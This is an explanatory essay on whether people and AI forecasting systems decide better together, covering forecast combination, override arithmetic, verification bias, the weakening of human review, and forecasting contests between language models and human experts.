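# When AI forecasts better than the experts: do people and AI decide better together?

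## Forecasts, decisions and what counts as a gain

Much of running an organisation consists of small, recurring decisions about the near future, such as how many chilled meals a shop should stock for Friday, how many nurses a ward needs on a winter night, what to charge for a seat, and where to warn of a storm. Each rests on an operational forecast, meaning a prediction that feeds a recurring decision. Staff used to make these forecasts from experience, perhaps with a spreadsheet. Software now makes many of them, and in a growing number of tasks an artificial intelligence (AI) system forecasts more accurately than the experts who still make the decisions. Whether the organisation benefits also depends on the people who turn the forecast into an order or a roster, because they can introduce errors as well as correct them.

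### From the sales data to the shelf

For the chilled meals, the software uses the store's past sales, the price and the calendar to produce an overnight forecast of about 100 meals for Friday. An ordering rule then turns the forecast into a recommended order quantity. It sets a target stock by weighing the cost of an empty shelf against the cost of throwing food away, then subtracts what the store already has or expects from earlier orders.

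In the morning the department manager sees the proposal on a screen. The manager can defer to it and order that quantity, override it, or ignore it and order what the department always orders on a Friday. Overriding covers any human change to the system's forecast or recommendation, including outright rejection. The depot delivers the order, customers buy or leave without buying, and the day's sales become part of the data for the next forecast.

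Company records make these responses hard to tell apart. A manager who never opened the screen and one who thought hard and disagreed both place an order that differs from the proposal. Adherence, the share of recommendations that people carry out as given, measures what they did but not why. The word "defer" can also mislead, because in machine learning "deferral" usually has the opposite meaning, that the system hands a case over to the person, as in much of the work that *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reviews.

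Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, argue for keeping the manager because ordering formulas rest on rigid assumptions. The formula they test assumes that demand stays steady, that deliveries take as long as the supplier promised and that no shipment goes missing. A manager may have private information, meaning relevant knowledge that the system's data lack, such as that a football match has moved to Friday.

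Either following or overriding a system can therefore be right or wrong. Campagner and colleagues sort decisions by who was right before the final choice. If the system was right and the person wrong, following the system corrects a mistake and overriding it does damage. If the person was right and the system wrong, the reverse is true. Algorithm aversion is choosing human judgment over an algorithm despite knowing that the algorithm performs better, so a single rejected recommendation does not prove it. Automation bias is accepting a system's output when one's own evidence shows it to be wrong.

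### Three baselines

In an invented example, managers working from experience miss Friday's demand by 20 meals on average, the software alone misses by 10, and managers who see the software's forecast before settling on their own miss by 13. The AI helped the managers, but they still did worse than the software alone. The head of stores could honestly report that errors fell by about a third, but the finance director would still have reason to ask why anybody reviews the orders.

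Augmentation means that people with AI do better than people alone. Synergy means that they do better than both people alone and the AI alone. Augmentation is easy to achieve when the software is good. If the managers had copied the software's number every time, their error would have dropped from 20 to 10. That would have been a larger augmentation than the one they achieved, even though they would have contributed nothing to the forecast. Synergy requires the person to add something, and even a person who forecasts worse than the AI can do that if the two make different errors.

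To tell the claims apart, an evaluation needs to measure the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, but most lack one of these. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a running meta-analysis of experiments with generative AI, collected 1,955 measured effects of giving people an AI system, but only 171 of them came with a measurement of the AI working alone. In those 171, the combination did worse, on average, than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The other 1,784 comparisons can show that people gained from the AI, but not whether human review made the AI's answer better or worse.

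Even when a study tests people alone, AI alone and the two together, the result depends on what "alone" means. Baek and colleagues had 69 participants play a classroom inventory game, ordering fashion products with real sales histories. The score was profit as a share of what a player would earn by meeting all demand with no leftover stock. Players who saw a standard formula's recommendation scored 0.466. A large language model that received the same recommendation and ordered without human help scored 0.482. Players who saw both recommendations, with the model's reasoning, scored 0.534. That is synergy by the usual definition, but the "human" baseline already included the formula's recommendation, and no group played without it. This is the right comparison for a retailer that has used such a formula for years, but it doesn't measure how well people do unaided.

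Baek and colleagues also show that the joint average can exceed both the software's average and the managers' average even when no manager beats the better of the software and their own unaided judgment. In their example, the software scores 50, while half the managers score 40 alone and the other half 60, so managers also average 50. If the weak managers copy the software and the strong ones ignore it, they score 50 and 60, for a joint average of 55. The company gains, but only because the right managers followed the software. In the classroom game, some players gained more than this. The researchers estimate that at least 30% to 60% of players, depending on the product, did better than either they or the AI would have done alone.

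### A more accurate forecast can be a worse order

So far we have judged forecasts by their error. But a store loses money on both empty shelves and wasted food, and the two rarely cost the same. Suppose Friday's demand is equally likely to be 90 or 110 units. Each missing unit costs 3 (a lost sale, an annoyed customer) and each surplus unit costs 1. If the store orders exactly the forecast amount, four possible forecasts compare as follows.

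| Forecast and order | Average error | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 30 |
| 100 | 10 | 20 |
| 110 | 10 | 10 |
| 112 | 12 | 12 |

If demand is equally likely to be 90 or 110 units, and the store loses 1 for each unit left over and 3 for each unit short, ordering 100 costs 10 or 30, an average of 20. Ordering 112 costs 22 or 2, an average of 12. A forecast of 112 therefore leads to a lower average cost than a forecast of 100, even though its average error is larger (12 units rather than 10). Forecasts of 90, 100 and 110 all have the same average error, but ordering 90 costs 30 on average and ordering 110 costs only 10.

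The best order here is 110. The cost of a missing unit divided by the sum of the two costs is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. Operations researchers call this ratio the critical fractile, and it means that the store should stock enough to cover demand on at least three Fridays in four. An order of 90 is too small because it covers only half of them. A good decision therefore needs the forecaster to supply some idea of the spread as well as a central number, and it needs a rule that accounts for the two costs.

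This makes a planner harder to judge, because whether an adjustment helps depends on what happens to the forecast afterwards. Firms often measure forecast value added, the change in forecast accuracy that one step in the process produces, such as a planner's adjustment. A planner who raises the forecast from 100 to 112 increases the error by 2, so the value added is negative, but the change saves the store 8. The result is different if the ordering rule already adds a cushion of 10 units to every forecast. Without the planner, the rule would have turned the forecast of 100 into an order of 110, at a cost of 10. With the planner's 112, it orders 122 and the average cost is 22, which is higher than with neither the cushion nor the planner.

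In ordinary retail, more accurate forecasts don't always lead to lower costs, but the differences are small. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Marik, Saha and Chatterjee (2026) ran seven forecasting models on food sales from Californian Walmart stores and set each order equal to the forecast. When a missing unit cost five times as much as a surplus one, the most accurate model, a neural network, had an average daily cost of 3.704, compared with 3.674 for a slightly less accurate network. When they cut the shortage cost to twice the surplus cost, the more accurate network became the cheaper one, even though the forecasts were unchanged. The crudest method was the worst on both accuracy and cost.

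In *Accuracy Is Not Service*, Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026) found that more accurate methods of forecasting spare-parts demand tended to fill fewer orders. They studied a logistics contractor whose customers count an order as filled only if every part in it is available, and replayed 20,330 real orders under 38 forecasting methods, all with the same stocking rule. The rank correlation between accuracy and service was −0.555. Most months bring no demand for a typical part, so a forecast near zero is usually almost right but leaves no stock when an order does come. TimesFM, a modern pretrained model, ranked 8th for accuracy and filled 54% of orders completely. Croston's method, which dates from 1972, ranked 35th and filled 86%.

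Much of the reversal comes from feeding differently biased forecasts into one fixed stocking rule, as many companies do, so it doesn't show that bad forecasts are good for business. Croston's method over-predicts, and its service came with nearly four times as much inventory as TimesFM's. When Chin and colleagues tuned the stocking rule to suit each method's costs, the correlation shrank to −0.278, which could be due to chance. On Walmart data, with a simpler measure of service, it turned positive.

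### Meehl and the broken leg

Researchers were comparing experts with formulas long before AI. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the comparison to a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 background factors were in each prisoner's favour. Prison psychiatrists did slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail.

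Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, took up the general question of whether an expert's judgment or a formula predicts better from the same facts about a person in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He found 16 to 20 studies, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the expert or better. The passages in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* show that Meehl was more careful than his reputation suggests. He pointed out that nearly all the studies predicted success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis, and he wanted further research on where each method works best.

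One of his cases already included something like the third baseline. Fourteen counsellors predicted the first-year grades of 543 college students, and the result was what is now called augmentation without synergy. Poor predictors who could use the formula's table caught up with the good ones. Counsellors who knew the formula's prediction still tended to be less accurate than the formula, though the difference was of borderline significance.

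Later evidence pointed the same way. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues of studies on health and human behaviour, put the average advantage of formulas at about 10%. An earlier summary by Grove and Meehl counted 136 studies, of which 64 favoured the formula, 64 were roughly ties and 8 favoured the expert. The formula never had more information than the expert, and in most studies it had less. Even a tie gives some reason to prefer the formula, since it is usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least twelve times as much as a clerk with an equation. All this evidence concerns patients, students and prisoners, not stock or storms. It also mostly compares the expert alone with the formula alone, so we can learn little from it about an expert who can see the formula's answer and change it.

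In Meehl's best-known example, a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but the professor broke a thighbone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Anyone who knew about the injury would reject the forecast. Rare cases like this, in which a person knows a decisive fact missing from the model, are called broken-leg cases, and they are the standard argument for letting people override the model's forecasts.

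Grove and Meehl answer with arithmetic. Suppose an expert and a formula each make the same 100 yes-or-no predictions and agree on 80, where they are right or wrong together. On the other 20, exactly one of them is right. If the expert is right on more than 10 of these, the expert is more accurate overall. Experts hardly ever are, so their departures from the formula cannot, as a rule, be right more often than wrong. The argument is sound, but it covers all disagreements together. Grove and Meehl concede that in many of these the expert has merely weighed the same facts differently, or inconsistently, rather than spotted a broken leg. The overall result could therefore hide a few excellent overrides among a larger number of careless ones. They advise overriding seldom and setting a high threshold, but they knew of no study that had tested this advice.

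The cast is so persuasive because the fact and its consequence are both beyond doubt. The same is true of a lost shipment, but not of a hunch that customers "feel" ready to spend. In the simulations of Baek and colleagues, the standard formula performed very badly when shipments were lost because it could not detect the losses. When each order had a one-in-four chance of never arriving, the formula alone scored 0.154, while a language model that could see the delivery record and revise the formula's order scored 0.385 with no person involved. Whether a fact counts as private information thus depends on the system as well as on the person, and a better system leaves fewer such facts to the manager. Some still remained in the classroom game, where players stepped in when the language model failed to notice that an order was lost.

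## When a less accurate human can still improve an AI forecast

A manager can improve an AI system's forecast even without knowing anything the system doesn't, because averaging their two forecasts partly cancels the errors if they err in different ways. In 1969 Bates and Granger worked out how much weight to give each forecast in such an average. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the next fifty years of research, explains that with the right weights, the combination's errors never vary more than those of the better forecast.

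### How much the weaker forecaster should count

Suppose the software and the store's manager forecast Friday's demand separately, and neither is too high or too low on average. The software's typical error is 8 meals and the manager's is 12. ("Typical error" here means the square root of the average squared error, which gives large misses more weight than a plain average does.) Their errors have a correlation of 0.3, so the two forecasts tend somewhat to miss in the same direction, as they would if neither anticipated a sudden heatwave.

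Write a for the AI's typical error, h for the human's, r for the correlation and w for the weight on the human's forecast. The AI's forecast gets the remaining weight, 1 − w. The average squared error of the combination is then

(1 − w)²a² + w²h² + 2w(1 − w)rah

When w is zero, this is a², the software's own squared error. Shifting a very small weight to the manager changes it by roughly −2wa(a − rh), which reduces it only if rh is smaller than a. The manager should therefore get a positive weight only if the correlation is below a/h, the ratio of the AI's error to the human's. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016) give the same condition in *The forecast combination puzzle*. In the example the ratio is 8/12, or about 0.67. A correlation of 0.3 is well below that, so adding the manager's forecast helps even though its errors are 50% larger than the software's.

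The best weight on the manager's forecast is a(a − rh) / (a² + h² − 2rah) = 35.2 / 150.4, or about 0.23, which lowers the typical error from 8 to about 7.5. Any weight up to about 0.47, twice the best one, beats the software alone. If the company weights the two forecasts equally, the error rises to 8.15, and the company could easily conclude that the manager's forecast doesn't help. The table shows how much these results depend on the correlation.

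| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the manager | Error with best weight | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 6.66 | 7.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 7.47 | 8.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.07 | 7.97 | 8.99 |
| 0.8 | −0.24 | 7.81 | 9.51 |

The weight in the last row is negative because, at a correlation of 0.8, the two forecasters share most of their error, and that shared error affects the manager's forecast more. If the manager's number is above the software's, the truth therefore probably lies below both. *Too similar to combine?* reports that forecasters usually ignore negative weights or set them to zero, which in this case means using the software alone.

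Armstrong's *Combining Forecasts*, an older review of the evidence, found that forecasts are almost always positively correlated, often highly. To reduce the correlation, it recommends using different data or different methods. By that standard, a manager who works from the same sales chart as the software has little to add, and one who sees the software's number before choosing a forecast will probably add even less.

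The company also has to estimate the weight from past errors, and Claeskens and colleagues show that this reduces the gain. In the simplest case, uncertainty about the weight increases the squared error by the variance of the estimated weight times the variance of the gap between the two forecasts. This helps explain the long-standing puzzle of why plain averages often beat supposedly optimal weights. In our example, 30 Fridays of records would give the weight a standard error of about 0.11, and the combined error would be about 7.6 instead of 7.5. With only seven Fridays, almost all of the gain would disappear. But plain averaging would not be a good alternative here, because the two forecasters differ too much in accuracy.

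The formula also assumes that both forecasts are unbiased and that errors in either direction cost the same. *Forecast combinations* cites work showing that the best weights shift, sometimes strongly, when shortages and leftovers have different costs. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) notes that, under squared error, the classical weights depend only on the long-run averages of the errors and their products. So the manager's forecast gets a 23% weight every Friday, even when the manager knows about the football match and the forecast should count for far more.

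### Good overrides and bad overrides

An override lets the person's influence vary from case to case. It is also the only option in many yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to issue a storm warning. Campagner and colleagues prove a simple condition for synergy in such decisions. Suppose the AI is more accurate than the person, and the final decision always follows the two when they agree. Then the final decision can differ from the AI's only when the person disagrees and insists. Each override that corrects an AI error adds one correct decision to the AI's score, and each override that reverses a correct AI decision takes one away. Because the AI is already more accurate than the person, the pair achieves synergy exactly when the overrides that correct errors outnumber those that introduce them.

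Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven sets of medical decisions. In one, radiologists judged knee MRI scans, saw a simulated AI's answer and then gave a final answer. They were right 76% of the time alone and 77% with the AI's help, while the AI was right 80% of the time. They made 202 good overrides and 238 bad ones. They also changed 11 answers from right to wrong after the AI had agreed with them, and one from wrong to right. A fair coin tossed 440 times would produce a gap of at least 36 between heads and tails about one time in ten, so the override counts are weak evidence that these radiologists' overrides did harm and no evidence that they did good.

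Four of the seven data sets showed no synergy, and in all four the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. In the three with synergy, the clinicians were more accurate, though in one, on spinal X-rays, only by 79% to 78%. Campagner and colleagues call this pattern a "dominance trap". They suggest that users can come to rely too much on a strong AI and so make fewer of the corrections on which synergy depends.

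The knee MRI counts don't fit that explanation well. The radiologists and the AI disagreed 507 times, and the radiologists kept their own answer 440 of those times. They gave up a correct answer for a wrong one only 21 times, but kept a wrong answer 238 times when the AI was right. In the other three data sets without synergy, clinicians also lost far more by keeping wrong answers than by accepting wrong ones from the AI.

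Grove and Meehl's arithmetic gives a simpler explanation. A person who is wrong in most disagreements with an AI loses accuracy by overriding it indiscriminately. In the MRI data, the AI was right in 284 disagreements and the radiologists in 223, so to break even the radiologists had to be about 1.27 times as likely to override the AI when it was wrong as when it was right. They overrode 91% of its wrong answers and 84% of its right ones, a ratio of 1.08. If the AI had been right in 80% of the disagreements, they would have needed a ratio of 4 to break even. A better AI therefore requires more discernment from the person overruling it, even if that person is as diligent as before.

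People can still achieve synergy with an AI when they reject some of its good advice. In a study of ulcerative colitis, clinicians rejected correct AI answers 345 times and accepted only 174 corrections. They still reached 84% accuracy, slightly above their own 83% and the AI's 80%, because they also made 494 good overrides. The simple condition assumes that people keep the answers they share with the AI, but doctors in the X-ray study changed such answers 26 times, 16 for the worse and 10 for the better. Their 45 good overrides, against 9 bad ones, more than made up for the net loss, and they reached 88%.

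A hospital can use this condition to find out whether last year's overrides improved accuracy, but not to decide whether to allow the next override. The condition also counts a missed injury and a false alarm equally, so a team could fail to meet it and still prevent more harm than the AI alone.

### Why confidence is not enough

When a person and an AI disagree, following whoever is more confident can go wrong even if both give calibrated probabilities, as Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) show in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. Calibrated means, for example, that 60% of the events a forecaster gives a 60% chance do happen.

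Take 20 invented Fridays on which the software and the manager each give a probability that the meals will sell out.

| Fridays | Software | Manager | Sold out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20% | 20% | No |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | No |
| 3 | 60% | 20% | Yes |
| 3 | 20% | 60% | Yes |

The software and the manager are both calibrated. The software gave a 20% chance on 15 Fridays, and the meals sold out on three of them. It gave a 60% chance on the other five, and they sold out on three. The manager's forecasts have the same totals. If each predicts a sell-out whenever the probability is above one half, each is right on 15 of the 20 Fridays. But whenever they disagree, the one who gives 20% is more confident and is wrong. Following the more confident forecaster is therefore right on only 12 Fridays, fewer than either alone. Averaging the probabilities is also right on only 12, because it gives 40% on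 the Fridays when they disagree.

Peng and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a fixed rule for turning calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no never does worse than the less accurate party, in any possible situation, it must in effect always follow the same party. The one exception is that a calibrated manager who puts the chance at exactly 0 or 100% can safely overrule the software, which is the purest broken-leg case. Overruling it at 95% is not safe, because a probability that is right on average may be badly wrong on the days when the software disagrees.

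The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed, so it does not imply that averaging usually fails, and a company will not face every situation the theorem covers. Peng and colleagues describe two ways around this limit. The first is independence, as in a jury whose members err separately, but nobody can guarantee that a manager and a program do. The second is to collect data on how the two behave together. In the example, the meals sold out on exactly the days when the manager and the software disagreed, so a company that had kept both forecasts and the outcomes could have been right on all 20 days. But many ordering systems have no reason to store the manager's original forecasts once the order has gone out, and without them the company could not have found the pattern.

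### Counting the same evidence twice

Real managers do not apply a fixed formula, and they seldom know how much their own evidence overlaps with the AI's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when people ignore this overlap altogether. It splits the effect of AI assistance into the value the forecast adds to what the person already knows and the value the person loses by using the forecast badly. If the loss is larger, the person would have done better without the AI.

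A human's judgment can add a lot to an AI's when the two rely on different evidence. In one example, one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy patients. After one alarm, the chance that the patient is ill is only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If the doctor and the AI rely on different evidence, two alarms raise the chance to 83.1%. But if both are responding to the same shadow on the same X-ray, the second alarm adds almost no information, and a doctor who treats it as confirmation will be much too confident.

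To study such cases, Amin and colleagues imagine many small pieces of evidence about the outcome. For Friday's meals, these might be last year's sales, the weather, a promotion or the roadworks outside. The person has some of the pieces and the AI has some. Information overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. At an overlap of two-thirds, the manager already has two of every three pieces behind the AI's forecast.

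Amin and colleagues assume that the manager commits correlation neglect, which means treating the AI's forecast as independent evidence even though both draw on the same facts. If last week's promotion has already led the manager to expect 110 meals, and the software forecasts 110 for the same reason, the manager takes the agreement as confirmation and gives the promotion too much weight. A perfectly rational manager would respond only to the information in the forecast that they didn't already have. Amin and colleagues base their assumption on earlier experiments, including one with radiologists.

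Three regimes follow. In the impairment regime, the person does best without seeing the AI's forecast. In the complementarity regime (synergy, in the terms used here), the person with the AI does better than either alone. In the automation regime, the AI does best by itself. The table shows the boundaries between these regimes, calculated from their formulas. The strength of evidence is measured by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error. The manager's own evidence and the general knowledge of what an ordinary Friday brings each have a strength of 1.

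| Overlap | Person best alone | Person with AI best | AI best alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | AI strength below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 67% | AI strength below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| 85% | AI strength below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

Even a weak AI improves the forecast if the human already has less than half of its evidence, although the shared evidence is counted twice. If the human already has more than half, a weak AI makes the forecast worse. With these numbers, once the overlap passes 75%, combining the two forecasts can't beat both forecasters working alone, so the company should use whichever one is better.

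Suppose the overlap is 67% and the AI is as strong as the manager. Either one alone has an average squared error of 0.50. A manager who allowed correctly for the overlap would reduce the error to 0.455, while one who ignores it gets 0.482, only about 40% of the possible improvement. With an AI half as strong, the manager who ignores the overlap ends at 0.507, slightly worse than with no AI. Across this range, using the AI changes that manager's error only slightly.

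Amin and colleagues also argue that overlap stays roughly constant as AI improves, provided that each new version draws more evidence from the same pool. The AI then picks up new and redundant facts in steady proportions. Those proportions can change if engineers connect a new source of data, such as a feed of local fixtures that includes the football match only the manager used to know about.

If the AI keeps improving while the overlap stays the same, every row of the table eventually leads to automation. Amin and colleagues call this outcome unavoidable, but it depends on their assumption that managers never get better at using the AI. In their model, a manager with any evidence that the AI lacks would always add something if they stopped double-counting. The model also leaves out the cost of the manager's time, which could justify automation much earlier, and habits other than double-counting,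 such as overconfidence. Amin and colleagues don't measure the overlap in any real task, so a company cannot yet tell which row applies to it.

### Why experience may not settle the matter

A manager can work with an AI indefinitely without learning its strengths, even if the manager has no dislike of machines. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) describes such a case. A doctor repeatedly decides whether to order a biopsy, with a recommendation from a machine that may be better or worse than the doctor. The biopsy reveals whether the recommendation was correct. If the doctor doesn't order one, nobody finds out, and the doctor's opinion of the machine doesn't change. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias.

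For example, suppose a good machine detects 90% of cancers and raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy patients, while a bad one detects 70% and raises a false alarm for 20%. A doctor has the good machine but doesn't know it. Of 100 patients, 10 have cancer. If the doctor follows the machine, biopsies will on average confirm 9 alarms and refute 9 others. Each confirmed alarm multiplies the odds that the machine is good by only 9/7, while each refuted alarm halves them. The doctor's confidence therefore falls, even though the machine is performing exactly as a good one should. It doesn't reflect most of the machine's correct results, the 81 healthy patients it cleared, because those patients don't get biopsies.

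Once confidence in the machine has fallen far enough, the doctor goes back to relying on personal judgment. The doctor then biopsies some patients whom the machine would have left alone, and so sees some of its correct negatives too. Confidence recovers, the doctor starts following the machine again, and the cycle repeats. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that if the machine is better than the doctor and cases that need action are rare enough, the doctor's belief swings back and forth forever. If such cases are common, the doctor eventually learns that the machine is better. But if the machine is worse than the doctor and such cases are common, most of its alarms prove correct, and the doctor may settle permanently on the false belief that it is better.

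*Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023), a summary from ESMT Berlin, the researchers' own business school, points out that people can habitually override a machine without mistrusting machines. The doctor who overrides in this model does not know that the machine is better, so the behavior does not meet the definition of algorithm aversion.

How far this applies to operational forecasts depends on which outcomes the organisation can observe. A storm comes ashore whether or not anyone followed the forecast, so a meteorologist can score both the human's forecast and the AI's every time. A shop is more like the biopsy case. If the software proposes 120 meals, but the manager orders 100 and all of them sell, nobody knows whether the other 20 would have sold. The model also assumes that the stakes are too high for experiments. If a company can risk following the software on a random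 sample of Fridays, or can count the customers who leave empty-handed, it can avoid this problem.

### When a better AI gets less checking

So far the human's effort has stayed fixed while the AI improved, but people who expect the AI to be right may check less. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker with a fixed number of hours who sets up each project, lets an AI attempt it and then reviews the result. More review catches more errors but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker chooses the review time that would produce the most successful projects if their opinion of the AI were correct.

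The table applies their formulas to a worker with 100 hours. Setting up a project takes one hour, and an hour of review catches 63% of the AI's failures.

| AI's real success rate | Worker's belief | Review per project | Projects | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 1.15 hours | 47 | 32 |
| 10% | 22% | 0.77 hours | 57 | 33 |
| 26% | 53% | None | 100 | 26 |
| 26% | 26% | 0.69 hours | 59 | 37 |

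The worker who overrates the weaker AI still gains a little from it. When a better AI arrives and the worker overrates it to the same degree, the worker stops reviewing. Successes then fall to 26, fewer than with the weaker AI or with no AI. With accurate beliefs, the same AI raises them to 37. Qi and Wang prove that whenever the worker overrates the AI by more than a certain factor, a better AI leads to worse results over some range of capability. A worker who underrates the AI wastes time on needless review, but results still improve as the AI improves, only more slowly.

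A worker with accurate beliefs about the AI is right to review less than a worker without AI. Reviewing less does harm when the worker cuts back further than the AI's real performance warrants. Even a well-informed worker may review less than the company wants. In Qi and Wang's model, the company pays for every use of the AI, but the worker ignores that cost and spreads the available hours over too many projects.

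Qi and Wang assume that the worker's mistaken opinion never changes, that all projects are alike, and that a failed project earns nothing but does no damage. They also assume that the human and the AI fail independently, which can overstate how much review helps. If the two rely on the same evidence, the worker will tend to miss the AI's mistakes, so an hour of review will catch fewer of them.

Qi and Wang summarise other recent models in which effort can weaken for different reasons. Lu and Tomlin (2025) show that introducing a prediction system may lead managers who forecast demand to put less effort into their own forecasts. That matters because private information can improve an order only if a manager first finds it. Bastani and Cachon (2025) study contracts between a company and the people who oversee its AI, and find that vigilance becomes harder to reward as the AI becomes more reliable.

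*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) considers a service that refers its riskiest cases to a team of experts while the AI's reliability drifts up and down. When reliability drops, more cases need human review, and there can be more than the team can handle. If the experts can review 50 cases an hour and referrals rise from 40 to 60 an hour, the backlog grows by 10 every hour. Wang and Rachev show that the service should refer fewer cases as the queue lengthens and more as the AI becomes less reliable. When workload and drift together are high enough, no policy can maintain the safety standard without the queue growing indefinitely. The model accounts for the labour and delay of each referral but assumes that the experts make no errors, so it probably overstates how much protection their review provides.

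An organisation may not notice that its reviewers are getting worse. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) calculates how large a test it would need to detect the decline. The test measures d′ ("d-prime"), a standard score for how well someone can tell faulty cases from sound ones. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25. In the paper's worked example, the reviewers' squared d′ is 2.71, while catching the required 90% of errors would take 8.56. A test of this size can easily detect that shortfall, but not the loss of skill over a single period, because the loss is only 0.37 in squared d′ and the standard error on that scale is about 0.8. To detect the decline, the organisation would have to test more cases, pool the results of several people or wait longer between tests.

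## Forecasting contests between AI and people

To predict how well a person and an AI will do together, a company first needs to know how accurate each is alone. The cleanest test is a prospective contest, in which both commit to their forecasts before anyone knows the outcome.

Testing on past events is easier, but a large language model's training data may include the outcome. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by the forecasting platform Metaculus, warns that models can't reliably ignore such information. A model that searches the web may also find an article from after the event, because search engines sometimes misdate pages. One system appeared to match a human crowd on 177 old Metaculus questions, but an informal check on other questions did not reproduce the result.

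A contest measures two of the three baselines, the person alone and the AI alone. It is much weaker evidence of what happens once a company adopts the winner. Contestants usually can't see the other side's forecast, and they don't have to order stock or answer for poor results. Managers at the company see the software's forecast, can override it, and may put less effort into their own because they have it. If their overrides make the forecasts worse, the company may gain little from a system that won its contest easily.

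### Thirty crowdfunding projects

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, ran a forecasting contest using Kickstarter, a website where inventors ask the public to fund new products. They took 30 American technology projects that were still collecting money and asked forecasters which would raise the most. All 30 launched after the training data of the 19 competing language models ended. The researchers collected the forecasts between October 31 and November 2, 2025, and deposited them in a public archive. Three campaigns closed during those days, but the forecasters didn't know the projects' names, so they could not easily look them up.

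Everyone worked from the same summaries of about 500 words, which covered the product, the team and the risks but left out the money raised so far and any comments from backers. Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons. The number of comparisons a project won determined its place in the model's ranking.

After excluding 22 people who seemed to have used AI or failed attention checks, the researchers had 346 managers, recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants. The managers covered the same 870 comparisons, usually three each, and the researchers combined their choices into one ranking. Three investors, all current students or recent graduates of a leading MBA programme, each ranked the whole set on paper while on camera.

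The table gives three measures of success. A rank correlation is 1 if the predicted order matches the real one exactly and 0 if the two are unrelated. The last column compares the money raised by the five projects each forecaster ranked highest with the money raised by the actual top five.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
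| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | About 50% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |

(Elsewhere Csaszar and colleagues put the best human at roughly 60% of pairs, but their detailed results give 67%, which also fits the correlation better.)

Thirty projects is a small sample, and the gap between the best model and the best investor has a p-value of 0.063, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The comparison also slightly favors the AI, because the researchers picked the best of 19 models after seeing the results, while a company has to choose beforehand. In a second round on 26 new projects, with no human forecasters, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 0.63 and a version of GPT-5 did better, at 0.69. GPT-5 Mini fell from 0.71 in the first round to 0.49.

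The 19 models averaged 0.51 in the first round, so a company that picked one at random, without knowing which would do best, could still have expected to do slightly better than the best of the three investors.

The managers' ranking was barely better than chance, yet their top five captured 85% of the money raised by the actual top five. This is because two projects, which raised $481,926 and $428,684, account for 78% of that money. The managers' top five must have included both, and the best investor's must have missed one. For someone choosing five projects to back, the managers' ranking would have worked about as well as those of the better models. As with the store's order for Friday, the most accurate forecast overall is not always much more useful for the decision.

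### Why averaging in a person lowered accuracy

Csaszar and colleagues also tested whether people and models would do better combined. They put each forecaster's scores on a common scale, so that more widely spread scores wouldn't count for more, and added them with equal weights. No pairing of a person with a model showed a gain. Gemini and the best investor together scored 0.67, below the 0.74 Gemini scored alone.

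The researchers warn that when a model is already much better than people, adding human judgment as a final filter can make its forecasts worse. They call this an "augmentation trap". Csaszar says it more bluntly in a university press release (Smelser, 2026, *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*), "If you include a human in the mix, performance decreases."

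Equal weights gave the investor far too much influence, so it's worth asking whether better weights would have helped. Csaszar and colleagues didn't test any, but their results allow a rough estimate. If c is the correlation between the two rankings, the equal-weight combination should have a correlation with the outcome of

(0.74 + 0.45) / √(2 + 2c)

This equals 0.67 when c is about 0.58, though the formula treats rank correlations as ordinary ones, which is only approximately right. By a version of the earlier condition for combining forecasts, the investor can add something only if c is below 0.45/0.74, or about 0.61, and 0.58 is just below that limit. The table shows what would have happened if the two rankings had been less alike.

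| Correlation between the rankings | Result with equal weights | Best weight on the investor | Result with best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 32% | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | 22% | 0.76 |
| 0.58 | 0.67 | 4% | 0.74 |

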